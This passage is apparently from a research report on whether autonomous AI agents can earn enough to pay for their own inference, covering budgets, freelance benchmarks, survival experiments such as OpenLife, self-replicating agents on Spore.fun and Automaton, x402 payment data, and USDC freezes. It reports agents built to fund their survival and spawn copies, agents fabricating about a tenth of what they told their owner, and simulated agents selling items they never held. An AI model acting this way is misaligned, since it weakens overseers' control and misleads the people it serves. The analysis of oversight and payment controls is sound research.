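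Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide profit between an agent's copies and their developer: each copy keeps what it earns, all copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy pays the developer part of its surplus. They expect the last two to appear first because both pay the developer. With a shared wallet, the developer can also stop the copies by withdrawing the money, so an agent can cover its costs and still be under the developer's control.

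### A monthly budget

The agent from the earlier price comparison makes 500 model calls a day and gets 80% of its input from the cache. Its other monthly expenses are assumed to be $10 for data and other tools, $10 to rent a small server, and up to $1 in transaction fees, because it prepays for inference.

The cost of failed attempts is harder to estimate. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models money to buy information for financial decisions. They used 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions with live data. Nine of the models fell for a seller's trap at least once, usually a repeated charge or a quote above the list price. The researchers counted the cost of a failed payment task as waste, along with part of the cost of an incomplete answer. On that measure, Claude Fable 5.2 wasted $21.00 of every $100 and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna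 wasted $70.80. All three researchers work for BlockRun, which sells inference to agents, though their results reflect poorly on agents as buyers.

If an agent wastes a share w of its spending, it wastes w / (1 − w) dollars for every dollar it spends usefully. That is 27 cents for Fable and $2.42 for Luna. The table applies these rates to inference and tools. It uses Luna's rate for GLM 5.3 Flash, another cheap model, which may overstate GLM's waste.

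| Monthly cost | GLM 5.3 Flash | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $24 | $1,248 |
| Tools | $10 | $10 |
| Hosting | $10 | $10 |
| Transaction fees | $1 | $1 |
| Failed attempts | $82 | $334 |
| Total | $127 | $1,603 |

Inference makes up most of the cost on Fable. On GLM, waste is the largest cost, so a cheap model that fails often can save much less than its price suggests. Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about a dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5, an efficient model, or $720 for a month of continuous use. That is between the totals for Fable and GLM.

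Agents can also waste inference without buying anything else. Evan Ratliff, who staffed a business with AI agents, joked to them about a company offsite. The agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates and used up $30 of API credit in two hours before Ratliff shut them down, according to R&D World.

Whether an agent covers its costs still depends on its revenue. The agent on GLM breaks even at $4.23 a day, so one $150 freelance job a month would be enough, but getting that job is difficult.

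### Completing a project and finding a client

The best evidence that agents can do paid work comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects in fields such as game development, 3D animation and architectural design. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9% and cost 25% more per text token.

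Suppose a project pays $100 if the client accepts the result, and clients accept as often as the index's judges do. An agent on Fable then earns an average of $41.30 for each project it wins. Its monthly costs are $1,269, excluding the allowance for failed attempts because including it would count rejected projects twice. The agent has to win 31 projects a month to cover these costs, compared with 508 at the 2025 success rate.

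About one project a day sounds feasible, which leaves roughly 480 model calls for each. But the index supplies the projects, while a freelancer also has to find clients, persuade them to hire a stranger, agree on a price, make revisions and collect the money, and can fail at any of these even if the work is excellent. A low price may help, but an agent that charges much less needs more clients to earn the same amount.

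In *Artificial Effort* (2026), the best models completed tasks for an average of less than 25 cents, a fraction of what a person would usually earn for similar work on a platform for paid research participants. That leaves a healthy margin for whoever has tasks to hand out, but an agent that has to find its own tasks also pays for the search, which this figure leaves out.

### Six agents that had to look for work

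*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested what the index leaves out. The team gave six agents $600 each and made each agent's survival depend on its budget. The agents used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and one ran on a local model. The team assigned no tasks and removed a standard instruction against pursuing self-preservation.

None of the six agents earned enough to keep running before its money ran out. From May 9, 2026, the researchers paid each agent $15 a day to keep the experiment running. In mid-June, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami. According to the paper, this was the first income any of the agents earned on its own.

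In *What Happens When an AI Agent Tries to Get a Job* (sami openlife, 2026), the agent sami reported that four days into its job search it had found only four ways for an agent to earn money: rewards for fixing software, two job markets for agents, and writing. It reported in *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (sami openlife, 2026) that it had submitted four software fixes worth up to $375, but the project's page then disappeared. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife later wrote that one of the job markets had rejected all its bids and two publishing platforms had closed its accounts.

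That post differs from the paper on both income and spending. It reports $50 from building a bot for a client in the second week, which the paper doesn't count as independent income. The researchers may have arranged the job, though neither account confirms it. For spending, the starting $600 plus $15 a day from May 9 comes to about $1,140 by day 79, less than half the agent's figure. On either figure, sami earned back less than 5% of what it cost.

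Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. Websites require phone numbers and tests meant to exclude software, so the researchers had to create accounts for the agents. The agents were also much worse at finding problems worth solving than at solving problems people gave them. The team kept changing the system during the run, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. The agents used models from early 2026 (sami ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6), and nobody has published a comparable trial with Fable 5.2.

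Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* later embellished the story, saying that five of the agents shut down and sami survived by freelancing. According to the researchers, the allowance was supporting all six.

Other agents have done about as well as sami. *My AI Agent Finally Made Money* (agenthustler, 2026) reports that an agent running on a small rented server made its first $6.74 after 41 days and more than 200 runs. Craft's *I am an autonomous AI agent*, written in the agent's own voice, reports two sales and $54 in ten weeks. These three agents averaged between $5 and $23 per 30 days, less than the GLM agent would spend on inference alone. These figures are unaudited, and some come from the agents themselves. Ratliff estimated that his agents fabricated a tenth of what they told him.

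Some agents have done better. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, more than enough to pay for a month of GLM. Another agent started with $50 and reached its goal of $750 to buy a computer, according to *I gave my AI agent $50*. On its first day, it made $3.55 from a pack of AI prompts. The next day, its owner's Reddit post about the experiment drew more than 200,000 views, and eight people paid for a product they could have had for free. Some of them probably paid because they liked the story, and fewer people will do that once such experiments are common.

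Agents can also sell services to each other, but Jin and colleagues found that x402 already has many sellers relative to its buyers, which makes it a hard market to enter. Theft and fraud could also bring in money. In a simulated marketplace in *BazaarBench* (2026), most of a rise in agents' earnings came with sales of items they had never held.

### Profit in simulated and real businesses

Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that hardly any tests measured an agent's revenue and its running costs together. Several tests have since come close to doing so, mostly by letting agents run imaginary companies.

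In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a model manages a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made an average net income of $15,925 and ran up a real API bill of $41.90. GPT-6 Astra had higher sales but a lower net income of $14,369, and its API bill was $116.10. Because the income is simulated, subtracting the real bill from it would mean little. Still, the figures suggest that inference is a minor expense for an agent with a working business, which the simulation provides.

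Other simulations are less encouraging. *AutoVend* (2026) compared five models with a simple fixed-rule program at running vending machines. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program on average. It also cost about 80 times as much in API charges as a model from DeepSeek, while its assets grew only 2.9 times as much. The DeepSeek model therefore got about 28 times as much growth from each dollar of inference. An agent down to its last $50 would do better with the DeepSeek model, but the more expensive model makes more money once inference costs are small compared with profits.

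In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) had models run an online shop based on real Alibaba data. Even the best model fell well behind strategies that people had designed.

An agent that meets the break-even condition can still run out of money, because the condition compares totals and ignores when revenue arrives. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), the platform delays paying out the money from each sale. An order of 40 items costs $2,447 on the first day and brings in no cash until day 16. The run ends if the agent's bank balance is negative for ten days in a row. By the budget above, an agent on Fable would need about $855 for running costs during those 16 days, on top of the price of the stock.

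Andon Labs has tried having AI run real shops. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office did so well that co-founder Lukas Petersson doubts a person could do much better. Petersson was speaking about his own company's product, and the article gives no profit figure. A vending machine in an office also has a ready supply of customers.

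The company's shop in San Francisco has had a harder start. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. An early report, *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, put the shop's revenue to date at $2,000. In that report, co-founder Backlund said Luna could handle each task separately but might lack the strategic sense to make the shop profitable. Luna chose two full-time workers, but Andon Labs employs them, so any profit the shop makes will have been made with a company's support.

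### Spore.fun's agents lived on speculation

Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala, a network that rents out protected processors, launched Spore.fun in December 2024 as a contest for survival among AI agents. The project did not look for customers. Hu and Rong followed it for four months and interviewed two of its developers.

Each agent ran inside a TEE and first issued its own joke token on Solana. It then posted on X to attract buyers, and the money from the token paid for its computing. If the token reached a total value of $500,000, the agent could reproduce. The software copied the agent's settings, such as how often to post, with random changes and launched a child with its own wallet and token. An agent that missed the target within a set time, for example 14 days, had to shut itself down and leave its remaining money to a common fund.

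The target was for a token's market value, its price multiplied by the number in existence, which is very different from cash. In May 2025, the original agent's token had a market value of $1.1 million, but the agent's wallet held about $114,000.

The agents paid for their computing and reproduced, as the developers intended. The original agent produced two others, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one. By May 18, 2025, all 13 descendants had stopped running, and only the original remained.

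Automated traders did much of the damage by buying up the first tokens in new launches before ordinary buyers could, which wiped out an early generation of agents. The developers rewrote the launch process twice to protect later ones. They also kept a switch that could shut down any agent, and X could suspend the accounts that the agents needed for publicity. So people did much more than watch, even though the project's rules limited them to roughly that.

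Hu and Rong describe these agents as self-funding, but most people who buy a joke token hope to resell it for more, so the agent's income depends on new buyers with the same hope. That makes a steady income unlikely, though one could argue that a token is a product like any other, and some buyers may have bought one just for entertainment. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) found that the median user of several platforms for AI investment agents lost money or roughly broke even, while the top 1% of profitable wallets took 81.4% of the gains.

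Trading other people's tokens isn't an obvious alternative. The team behind ElizaOS, the software that Spore.fun's agents used, told the same researchers that current agents can't trade effectively without human insight.

### Conway's Automaton

In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, free software for AI agents that are meant to earn their own money. Conway Research's *Automaton* describes the software as the first AI that can "earn its own existence". When an agent first starts, it creates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to sign in and get an API key. It then follows a starting instruction from its creator, repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out and checking the result.

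Its credit balance controls how it runs:

- Normal: the agent uses the most capable models and wakes often.
- Low compute: it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops nonessential tasks.
- Critical: it uses as little inference as possible and looks for any source of revenue.
- Dead: the balance is zero and the agent stops.

An agent with enough money can rent another virtual machine, fund a child agent's wallet and write the child's first instruction. It can also rewrite most of its own code. Under three fixed rules, it must never harm people, must earn money only through honest work, and must never deceive. In principle, this design covers everything up to level 4, but the software doesn't ensure that the agent has customers.

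The agents run on Conway Cloud, which rents them computers and sells them inference from models such as Claude and GPT for stablecoins, without requiring a human account. Although the system is meant to remove people from the payment process, Wen bought the servers himself. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he claimed that thousands of agents were running and said they used up the server credits within minutes each time he loaded another $1,000. He had reached the limit on his personal credit cards.

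Wen was vague about which agents made money, and said successful ones had no reason to reveal their methods. That is plausible, so the public record could be missing some profitable agents, but evidence of profits would be equally hard to find if there weren't any. The number of running agents doesn't show whether they are profitable, because an agent with a funded wallet runs whether or not it earns anything.

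In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis describes the finances of Fortune Cat, an Automaton-type agent, writing as the agent after more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. The agent had $7.61 in credit left, and the 371 worker agents it had started were no longer running. The post lists writing, paid tools and research as revenue models that "actually work", but it gives no earnings for any of them and ends by asking for tips.

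A similar platform, build or die, lists 66 stopped agents in *The Graveyard*, with a last message from each. Users shut some of them down, but the agents usually stopped because their deposits ran out. One had gone through 653 work cycles and had just added a newsletter sign-up form to its website.

### How long a gift lasts

An agent that can't earn its costs may still be able to buy inference for years with money it already has. Truth Terminal's $50,000 would pay for the GLM agent's inference for almost 33 years, or the Fable agent's for about two years and seven months, if the money kept its value and prices stayed the same. The original Spore.fun agent's wallet balance would pay for the Fable agent's inference for about six years.

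Earnings can make a gift last longer even when they fall far short of costs. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't need to make money all the time, since it can spend its reserves between profitable periods. The effect is small at present: on GLM, a gift of $600 lasts a little under five months, and earnings like sami's, about $19 a month, would add less than one more. A sponsor who sends $127 a month can keep the same agent buying inference for as long as its host and sellers allow.

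## What payment records show about who is buying

OpenLife and similar experiments each followed a handful of agents. Payment records cover far more activity, because x402 payments settle on public blockchains where anyone can count them. Analysts have counted well over 100 million. Most of these payments stayed within a group of linked wallets, and analysts can tie very few of the rest to an AI agent, although news reports often describe all of them as purchases by agents.

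### What counts as an agentic payment

An agentic payment is one that an AI agent decides to make. A person may supply the money and set a limit, but the agent picks the purchase without anyone approving it first.

Many published totals use a looser definition. Dune's *agentic payments* describes a data set that includes every x402 payment Dune can identify, along with MPP payments on Tempo's network. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, has also used "agentic transactions" for x402 payments in general, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*.

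Blockchain records alone aren't enough to apply the stricter definition. A developer might test a new paid service a thousand times, a script might buy a weather report every hour, and an agent stuck on a problem might pay a better model for help. In each case, a program signs an authorization with the same six items and a facilitator submits it. The ledger then shows two addresses, an amount and a time, but not whether a language model chose the purchase or what the payer got for the money.

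The blockchain doesn't show whether a payment used x402. The 402 reply and the rest of the web exchange pass only between the buyer and the server. The blockchain records just a USDC transfer under EIP-3009, and many other businesses use those transfers, including shops, trading sites and bridges (services that move tokens between blockchains).

### How the counting rule changes the total

*The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), from the blockchain data vendor Bitquery, counts every signed USDC authorization on five networks. The total for August 2026 is $2.59 billion in 18.3 million payments, but 88% of the money went through a single bridge contract on Arbitrum. Without that contract, the total is $317 million, which still includes a trading venue on Polygon and large transfers on Ethereum. The $2.59 billion figure measures the use of EIP-3009, and Bitquery concludes that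 agents contributed almost nothing to it.

Most other analysts narrow the count with a list of facilitators, and treat a payment as x402 only if a facilitator on the list submitted it. Four of the researchers who found the x402 security flaws have since measured what this does to the total. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied Base for 280 days, from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026, and got very different totals from different rules:

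- Every USDC transfer sent by any address that had ever submitted a signed authorization: $42.3 billion
- Every EIP-3009 transfer: $772 million
- EIP-3009 transfers submitted by one of 30 listed facilitators: $44.1 million

The last rule gives 136.7 million payments. The researchers combined two independent lists, which agreed on 29 of the 30 facilitators. But facilitators can change their addresses, so such lists need to be kept up to date. Bitquery found that the address publicly labeled as Coinbase's x402 facilitator had settled no payments on Base in the weeks Bitquery examined. Twenty wallets funded from a single source submitted nine out of ten payments, and Bitquery couldn't identify who owned them.

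Payments on Solana are harder still to identify, because its transfers carry no marker like the one EIP-3009 leaves. Ling and colleagues counted transfers for which a listed facilitator paid the fee, and found that one recipient received 64.5% of them. Bitquery counted payments of a cent or less for which anyone other than the owner paid the fee. On the day it sampled, no seller received more than 5.4% of them, though this method also picks up spam.

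Other analysts start from a list of facilitators and remove payments that look fake. Research that Visa commissioned with the data company Artemis excludes identified test payments and wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to simulate activity. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* shows how much such filters matter. For the same 30 days, x402's own website reported $24 million, the data company Allium found about $3 million, and Artemis's filter left $1.6 million. Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency companies, and has no obvious reason to prefer the smallest number.

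In September 2026, TRM Labs, another blockchain analytics company, reported a total of $52.7 million across three networks since May 2025, 99.6% of it in USDC (Hodge, 2026, *Who's Actually Paying?*). An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted more narrowly, including only payments through one settlement contract on Base. Most of their value came from a single day of circular transfers.

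The most widely reported figure comes from Chainalysis. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, gives its October count for Base.

| Source | Period and networks | What it counts | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitquery | August 2026; five networks | Every signed USDC authorization | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |
| Hodge, for TRM Labs | May 2025 to September 2026; Base, Solana and Polygon | Payments through known facilitators | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
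| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026; Base | Signed authorizations through 30 listed facilitators | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Chainalysis, according to Ishtiaque | To the end of September 2026; Base | x402 payments | 138.5 million | Not given |
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to April 21, 2026; mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | x402 payments, less identified tests and wash trading | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
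| *Web3 x AI Agents* | November 2025 to September 1, 2026; Base | Payments through one settlement contract | 432,913 | $130,171 |

Ling and colleagues also found $9.0 million on Solana, which brings their total for two networks to about $53 million, very close to TRM's figure. The Chainalysis count covers three more months than the count by Ling and colleagues but is only about 1% higher. At the average rate for the first half of 2026, roughly 145,500 payments a day, Base should have added another 14 million by the end of September, so the two teams must be counting different payments.

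Averages from these totals are misleading too, because a small number of large payments carry most of the money. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its own figures give an average of nearly 14 cents. Chainalysis found that more than 87% of payments were under 10 cents, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). But by early 2026, payments above $1 made up 95% of the value, according to an account of the same research by the Chinese financial news site FintecDaily, *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

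### Payments that go in circles

A list of facilitators can't be used to distinguish a purchase from a payment between two wallets that belong to the same person. Investigators usually spot fake trading by looking for automated payments, identical amounts and a common source of money. These signs don't work well here because real agents are also automated, they pay the same tiny price repeatedly, and a wallet company may fund thousands of them from one address.

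Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group by tracing who had funded each wallet and where recipients sent the money they received. They then sorted the payments on Base into three categories.

| Group | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money stays in a completely closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% | $23.9 million |
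| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed: the money reaches someone outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% | $12.8 million |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which sent 98% of the money back to the wallet that had funded the 337.

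A payment inside one group isn't evidence that a buyer chose an independent seller, but it could still reflect a real purchase. A company that manages wallets for its customers might record real purchases this way, and the researchers don't accuse anyone of faking the internal payments.

The paper puts the value of independent payments between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The team calculated the upper figure by subtracting only the fictitious payments from the $44.1 million total. This assumes that every internal payment reflected real demand and that every unattributed payment was genuine. Excluding the internal payments as well would lower the upper figure to $12.8 million.

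The lower figure counts only unattributed payments to services in Coinbase's public catalog, whose sellers the researchers could name. It leaves out all private and unlisted services, so the true value could be far higher. The true value could also be lower, because a seller could have paid itself from a wallet that the researchers failed to link to it.

The upper figure is more than 100 times the lower one, and there is no good way to narrow the gap using blockchain data. The researchers tried by asking seven people to judge from behavior whether 500 payers were real or artificial, then training statistical models on the answers. The models classed 88% of the payers in the unattributed group as artificial. This is weak evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, people who expect fake buyers to act like machines will also judge real agents to be fake.

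The finding that most payments are fictitious or internal is much firmer. If the team excludes every internal group identified only by shared funding, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments falls from 85% to 72%.

Inflating the payment count costs very little. The facilitator pays the gas fees, which totaled an estimated $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. Some websites rank services by their number of payments, and promoters of several crypto tokens cite the totals. When the leading facilitator introduced a fee on January 1, 2026, daily payments fell by about 684,000. Some of the largest groups were winding down in the same weeks, so the fee may not explain the whole drop.

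The payment count also grew without an increase in buyers. The number of paying wallets on Base fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 46,791 in December, while the average wallet went from 23 payments a month to 920. October's rush came from PING, a joke token that people could create by making x402 payments.

Bitquery's figures suggest that a few repeating patterns still dominated payments in August 2026. One wallet on Base had sent 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, about three every second. On Polygon, a few hundred addresses made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. Together these made up 83% of the payments that Bitquery had attributed to agents, mainly because of their small size. The other 17% came to about 2.2 million payments a month.

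Bitquery says agents moved about $57,000 in total on Base and Polygon, but 5.7 million one-cent payments on Polygon alone come to that much. At roughly 0.7 cents each, the Base wallet's payments would add about $92,000 over the 52 days.

### TRM's search for agents

TRM tried to estimate how much of the money agents had spent. According to Hodge, the company applied three filters to its $52.7 million total, removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.62 million of likely commerce. TRM doesn't mention tracing who funded the buyers, so a loop with hundreds of wallets, like the one Ling and colleagues found, might pass all three filters.

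The company then applied two tests to the payers. A payer passes the permissive test if a facilitator submitted its payments, the average was under $1 and the amounts varied. To pass the strict test, it must also have kept up this pattern for months and either paid more than one seller or joined a public registry of agents. Registration alone is weak evidence, since *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that on each of three networks, at most 15% of registry entries had a valid file listing a service.

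TRM concluded that between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened commerce, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months, appeared to come from agents. Hodge also reports that agents move roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. This figure must be based on something close to the strict test, which gives about $9,600 a month, because the permissive test would give around $120,000.

The tests assume that an agent shops around, while a script keeps paying the same price for the same thing. Hodge accepts that this may miss agents that use only one service. Buying inference is a good example, because an agent with a satisfactory model has little reason to switch:

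- An agent that pays Agent402's two-cent minimum for every call pays a constant price, so both tests treat it as a script.
- An agent that tops up its Venice balance pays at least $5 each time, so it fails the requirement for an average below $1.
- An agent that buys from several model companies through one gateway appears to use a single seller, and fails the strict test unless it has registered.

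An ordinary script can also be mistaken for an agent after a few months if it sends documents of different lengths to two inference sellers, because it then pays varying prices to more than one seller. The busy wallet on Base had paid 183,820 different prices. Metered inference might produce that pattern, but the blockchain doesn't show what the wallet was buying, or whether it was buying anything.

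TRM's percentages are therefore the results of two reasonable tests, not limits on the true share.

### How much of the money buys inference

Chainalysis found that inference was the largest category of purchases, according to FintecDaily. Wallets in the United States made 88.1% of the inference payments, and wallets in China made 0.1%. FintecDaily does not report what share of x402 spending went to inference.

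The site links the American share to the strong position of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But buyers with only a wallet normally reach those companies' models through gateways, so their payments would show up as the gateways' income. Chainalysis attributes China's tiny share to free domestic models such as DeepSeek's, which give developers less reason to pay foreign sellers. A single service can also dominate a category. For example, wallets in China made about 90% of the payments for checking code, mostly to a company called AgentLISA.

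TRM sorted the sellers it could identify into four types, including AI and agent services. In late 2025 most of the money went to speculation, with a burst of payments to one AI analysis service. Most of it then went to a single payment contract until mid-2026, when payments to AI services returned through a router that passes agents' payments on to other sellers. The AI and agent services category covers more than inference, and a payment to a router doesn't show which service the agent used.

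Levine's examples, which are mostly not text models, include web scraping from Firecrawl at a cent per query, browser sessions from Browserbase and image generation from Freepik. Of these, image generation counts as inference. All three companies also take cards, and Levine thinks x402 appeals to buyers who want to try a tool once without subscribing.

Payments under x402's "upto" scheme would be a useful sign of inference, because the scheme suits work of unpredictable length. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues found 11 addresses in Coinbase's catalog that offered it. Together, those addresses had ever earned at most $1,041, including fixed-price sales. However, sellers can use "upto" without being listed in the catalog, and the Permit2 version doesn't produce the EIP-3009 record that the researchers counted.

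Even a perfect count of blockchain payments would be a poor measure of inference, because sellers record many purchases only in their own books. The agent in the earlier price comparison makes 500 calls a day, and $5 of Venice credit lasts it about six days on GLM 5.3 Flash, so one blockchain payment covers about 3,000 calls. Buying the same number of calls from Agent402 would take about 3,000 payments, and the agent would look thousands of times more active while using no more inference.

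Batch settlement hides individual calls in the same way, and so do MPP sessions, as Dune notes. These counts also exclude Lightning payments and Cashu tokens. Resale can inflate the counts, because buying one answer through a service like Ampersend can produce two payments.

If agents spent all of TRM's monthly figure of $5,000 to $11,000 on inference, it would pay for 200 to 460 agents on GLM, or four to nine on Claude Fable 5.2. Prepaid use could make the real number of agents much larger, but only the sellers know how much prepaid use there is.

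### Whether anyone stands behind the payer

Chainalysis describes wallets that developers fund and agents spend from. According to Grigera Naón, the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. About 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. Grigera Naón takes this as a sign that developers now pay for continuing work instead of experiments.

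That may be right, but money going in circles would produce the same pattern. In one group that Ling and colleagues traced, the money came back 16 seconds after a wallet received it. Wallets in such a group spend quickly and get frequent deposits, even if no developer is paying for real work.

A repeat deposit could be an allowance from a developer or income from the agent's own customers, so it doesn't prove that the payer has a sponsor, either. But to cover its costs from x402 sales, an agent would need far more income than most sellers make. The GLM agent in the earlier budget costs $127 a month, while the median seller on Base collected $2.50 in August 2026, according to Bitquery. Of the catalog sellers that Ling and colleagues examined, only 97 had ever earned $100 or more in total, and the biggest earners belonged to the fictitious and internal groups. Few if any of these sellers could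 be agents that cover their costs through x402, although an agent could earn its money elsewhere.

Ling and colleagues also measured how much each payer's activity varied over the day, on a scale where zero means a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for regular customers of independent catalog services and 0.08 for the fictitious payers. The customers' daily rhythm suggests that people are involved, perhaps by giving agents tasks during working hours. An agent with no owner would have no reason to keep such hours, but if it paid at a steady rate, it would look like a fictitious payer on this measure.

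The records also wouldn't show when an agent lost its owner, as in the example of the developer who died. Levine's article is the opposite case, since a known person was behind the purchase. Its data came from Allium, which sells through x402, and cost 47 cents. A blockchain records a purchase like that as a few cents sent from one address to another, with no sign that the buyer was an investor writing an article.

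## Who can freeze, refuse or trace a payment

The argument for software that keeps buying inference ends with the premise that nobody on the payment path stops it. Payment records are a poor test of this, because a payment that a company refuses usually never reaches the blockchain. Following one payment and looking at everyone who handles it is more useful.

The developer from the earlier example buys 50 USDC with her bank card at an exchange and moves it to a wallet that her program can use. The program signs an authorization to pay one cent for a model call, a facilitator submits it on Base, and Circle's token contract moves the USDC to the seller. The seller then exchanges its USDC for dollars in a bank account. Coinbase could do every job in this chain except Circle's, since it sells crypto, manages wallets, runs the largest x402 facilitator and operates Base.

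### Where bank money becomes crypto

Exchanges have the clearest legal duties of anyone in the payment chain. They must identify their customers, check them against sanctions lists and report suspicious activity. On-ramps, which sell crypto for card payments and bank transfers, must do the same. Clarke argues in *Can AI Agents Buy Crypto?*, a guide for the on-ramp Banxa, that these checks prevent an agent from turning bank money into crypto by itself, because it has a wallet but no identity to verify and nobody can hold it responsible. Clarke expects agents to spend within accounts that people have opened.

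An exchange checks a customer's identity before the customer has any crypto. It can also lock an account in its own books as soon as it receives an order to do so. Fnnews (2026) reports that US authorities reached accounts at Binance, the largest crypto exchange, in a case about North Korean workers abroad.

But an exchange loses control of the money once the customer withdraws it. The developer's 50 USDC will still pay for 5,000 calls, whatever the exchange later learns about her. An agent funded by gifts or its own earnings may never deal with an exchange, though the people who pay it probably did.

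Even after a withdrawal, the provider of a managed wallet, such as Coinbase, can block a transfer that fails its sanctions check. This only affects developers who choose such a wallet. In 2019, the US Treasury's financial crimes office advised that a company doesn't become a money transmitter just by supplying software for self-held wallets, so it doesn't have to identify the software's users.

### What a freeze does inside the token contract

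Circle can freeze USDC even in a wallet that no company manages. The USDC contract contains a list of blocked addresses, and whoever has its "blocklister" role can add to the list, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*. Adding an address takes one blockchain transaction, so a freeze takes effect within seconds or minutes of the decision. Circle can also pause the whole contract or replace its code.

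Circle can block an address on every network where it issues USDC, and a blocked address can neither send nor receive the token. Circle can't block individual tokens, so if a thief sends $10 to a wallet that holds $500 of honest earnings, a freeze locks up all $510.

The freeze also stops x402 payments, even though the facilitator submits them instead of the wallet. x402 uses the same token contract's transferWithAuthorization function, which checks the payer's and the payee's addresses against the list before it moves any money. This blocks even authorizations that the program signed before the freeze. Normally the facilitator's simulated transfer fails, and the program gets another 402 before the model runs. If the freeze arrives in the second or two between the simulation and settlement, the seller has already run the model and doesn't get paid.

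Money that has already left the buyer's wallet is harder to freeze. Spending Venice credit doesn't move USDC, so only Venice can refuse it. A deposit for x402's batch settlement sits at the escrow contract's address, so freezing the buyer's wallet wouldn't stop the seller from collecting payments the buyer had already signed. Circle could freeze the escrow contract, but that would lock up every other buyer's deposit too.

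### When Circle acts and when it waits

Circle's written policy gives two grounds for blocking an address. One is a threat to USDC itself, such as the theft of a key that can create new tokens. The other is a law, regulation or legal order from an authority with jurisdiction over Circle. Circle's terms for USDC users are broader. They let it block any address that it decides, in its sole discretion, may be connected to illegal activity.

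Until recently, Circle mostly froze USDC only when legally ordered to. In August 2025, a Wisconsin court ordered it to freeze about 381,000 USDC that a scammer had taken, and it complied immediately, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. But in January 2026, prosecutors in New York complained to US senators that Circle refused to freeze tokens without a court order. A Milwaukee County detective told ICIJ of more than a dozen cases in which Circle had declined a request or the court order had come too late.

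Waiting to freeze stolen funds gives thieves time to move them. Gizmodo reports that in April, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a crypto trading platform, in 12 minutes, then moved about $232 million to another network without the funds being frozen. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, responded that the company freezes wallets when law enforcement or the courts tell it to. Circle's *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) calls for a safe-harbor law to protect issuers that act sooner.

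Circle moved much faster on October 29, when North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that Circle eventually froze $1.1 billion of USDC at the request of Binance and the US government. Tether, which issues the larger stablecoin USDT, froze over $1.5 billion in half an hour. A TRM Labs executive said the two companies had blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour (EconoTimes, *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds*, 2026).

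*Binance Hack* (Marquez, 2026) reports that a US court issued a restraining order on November 12. Circle had acted two weeks earlier. This may not mean that Circle will now freeze funds whenever a victim asks, because US sanctions on North Korea could have given it a legal reason to act at once.

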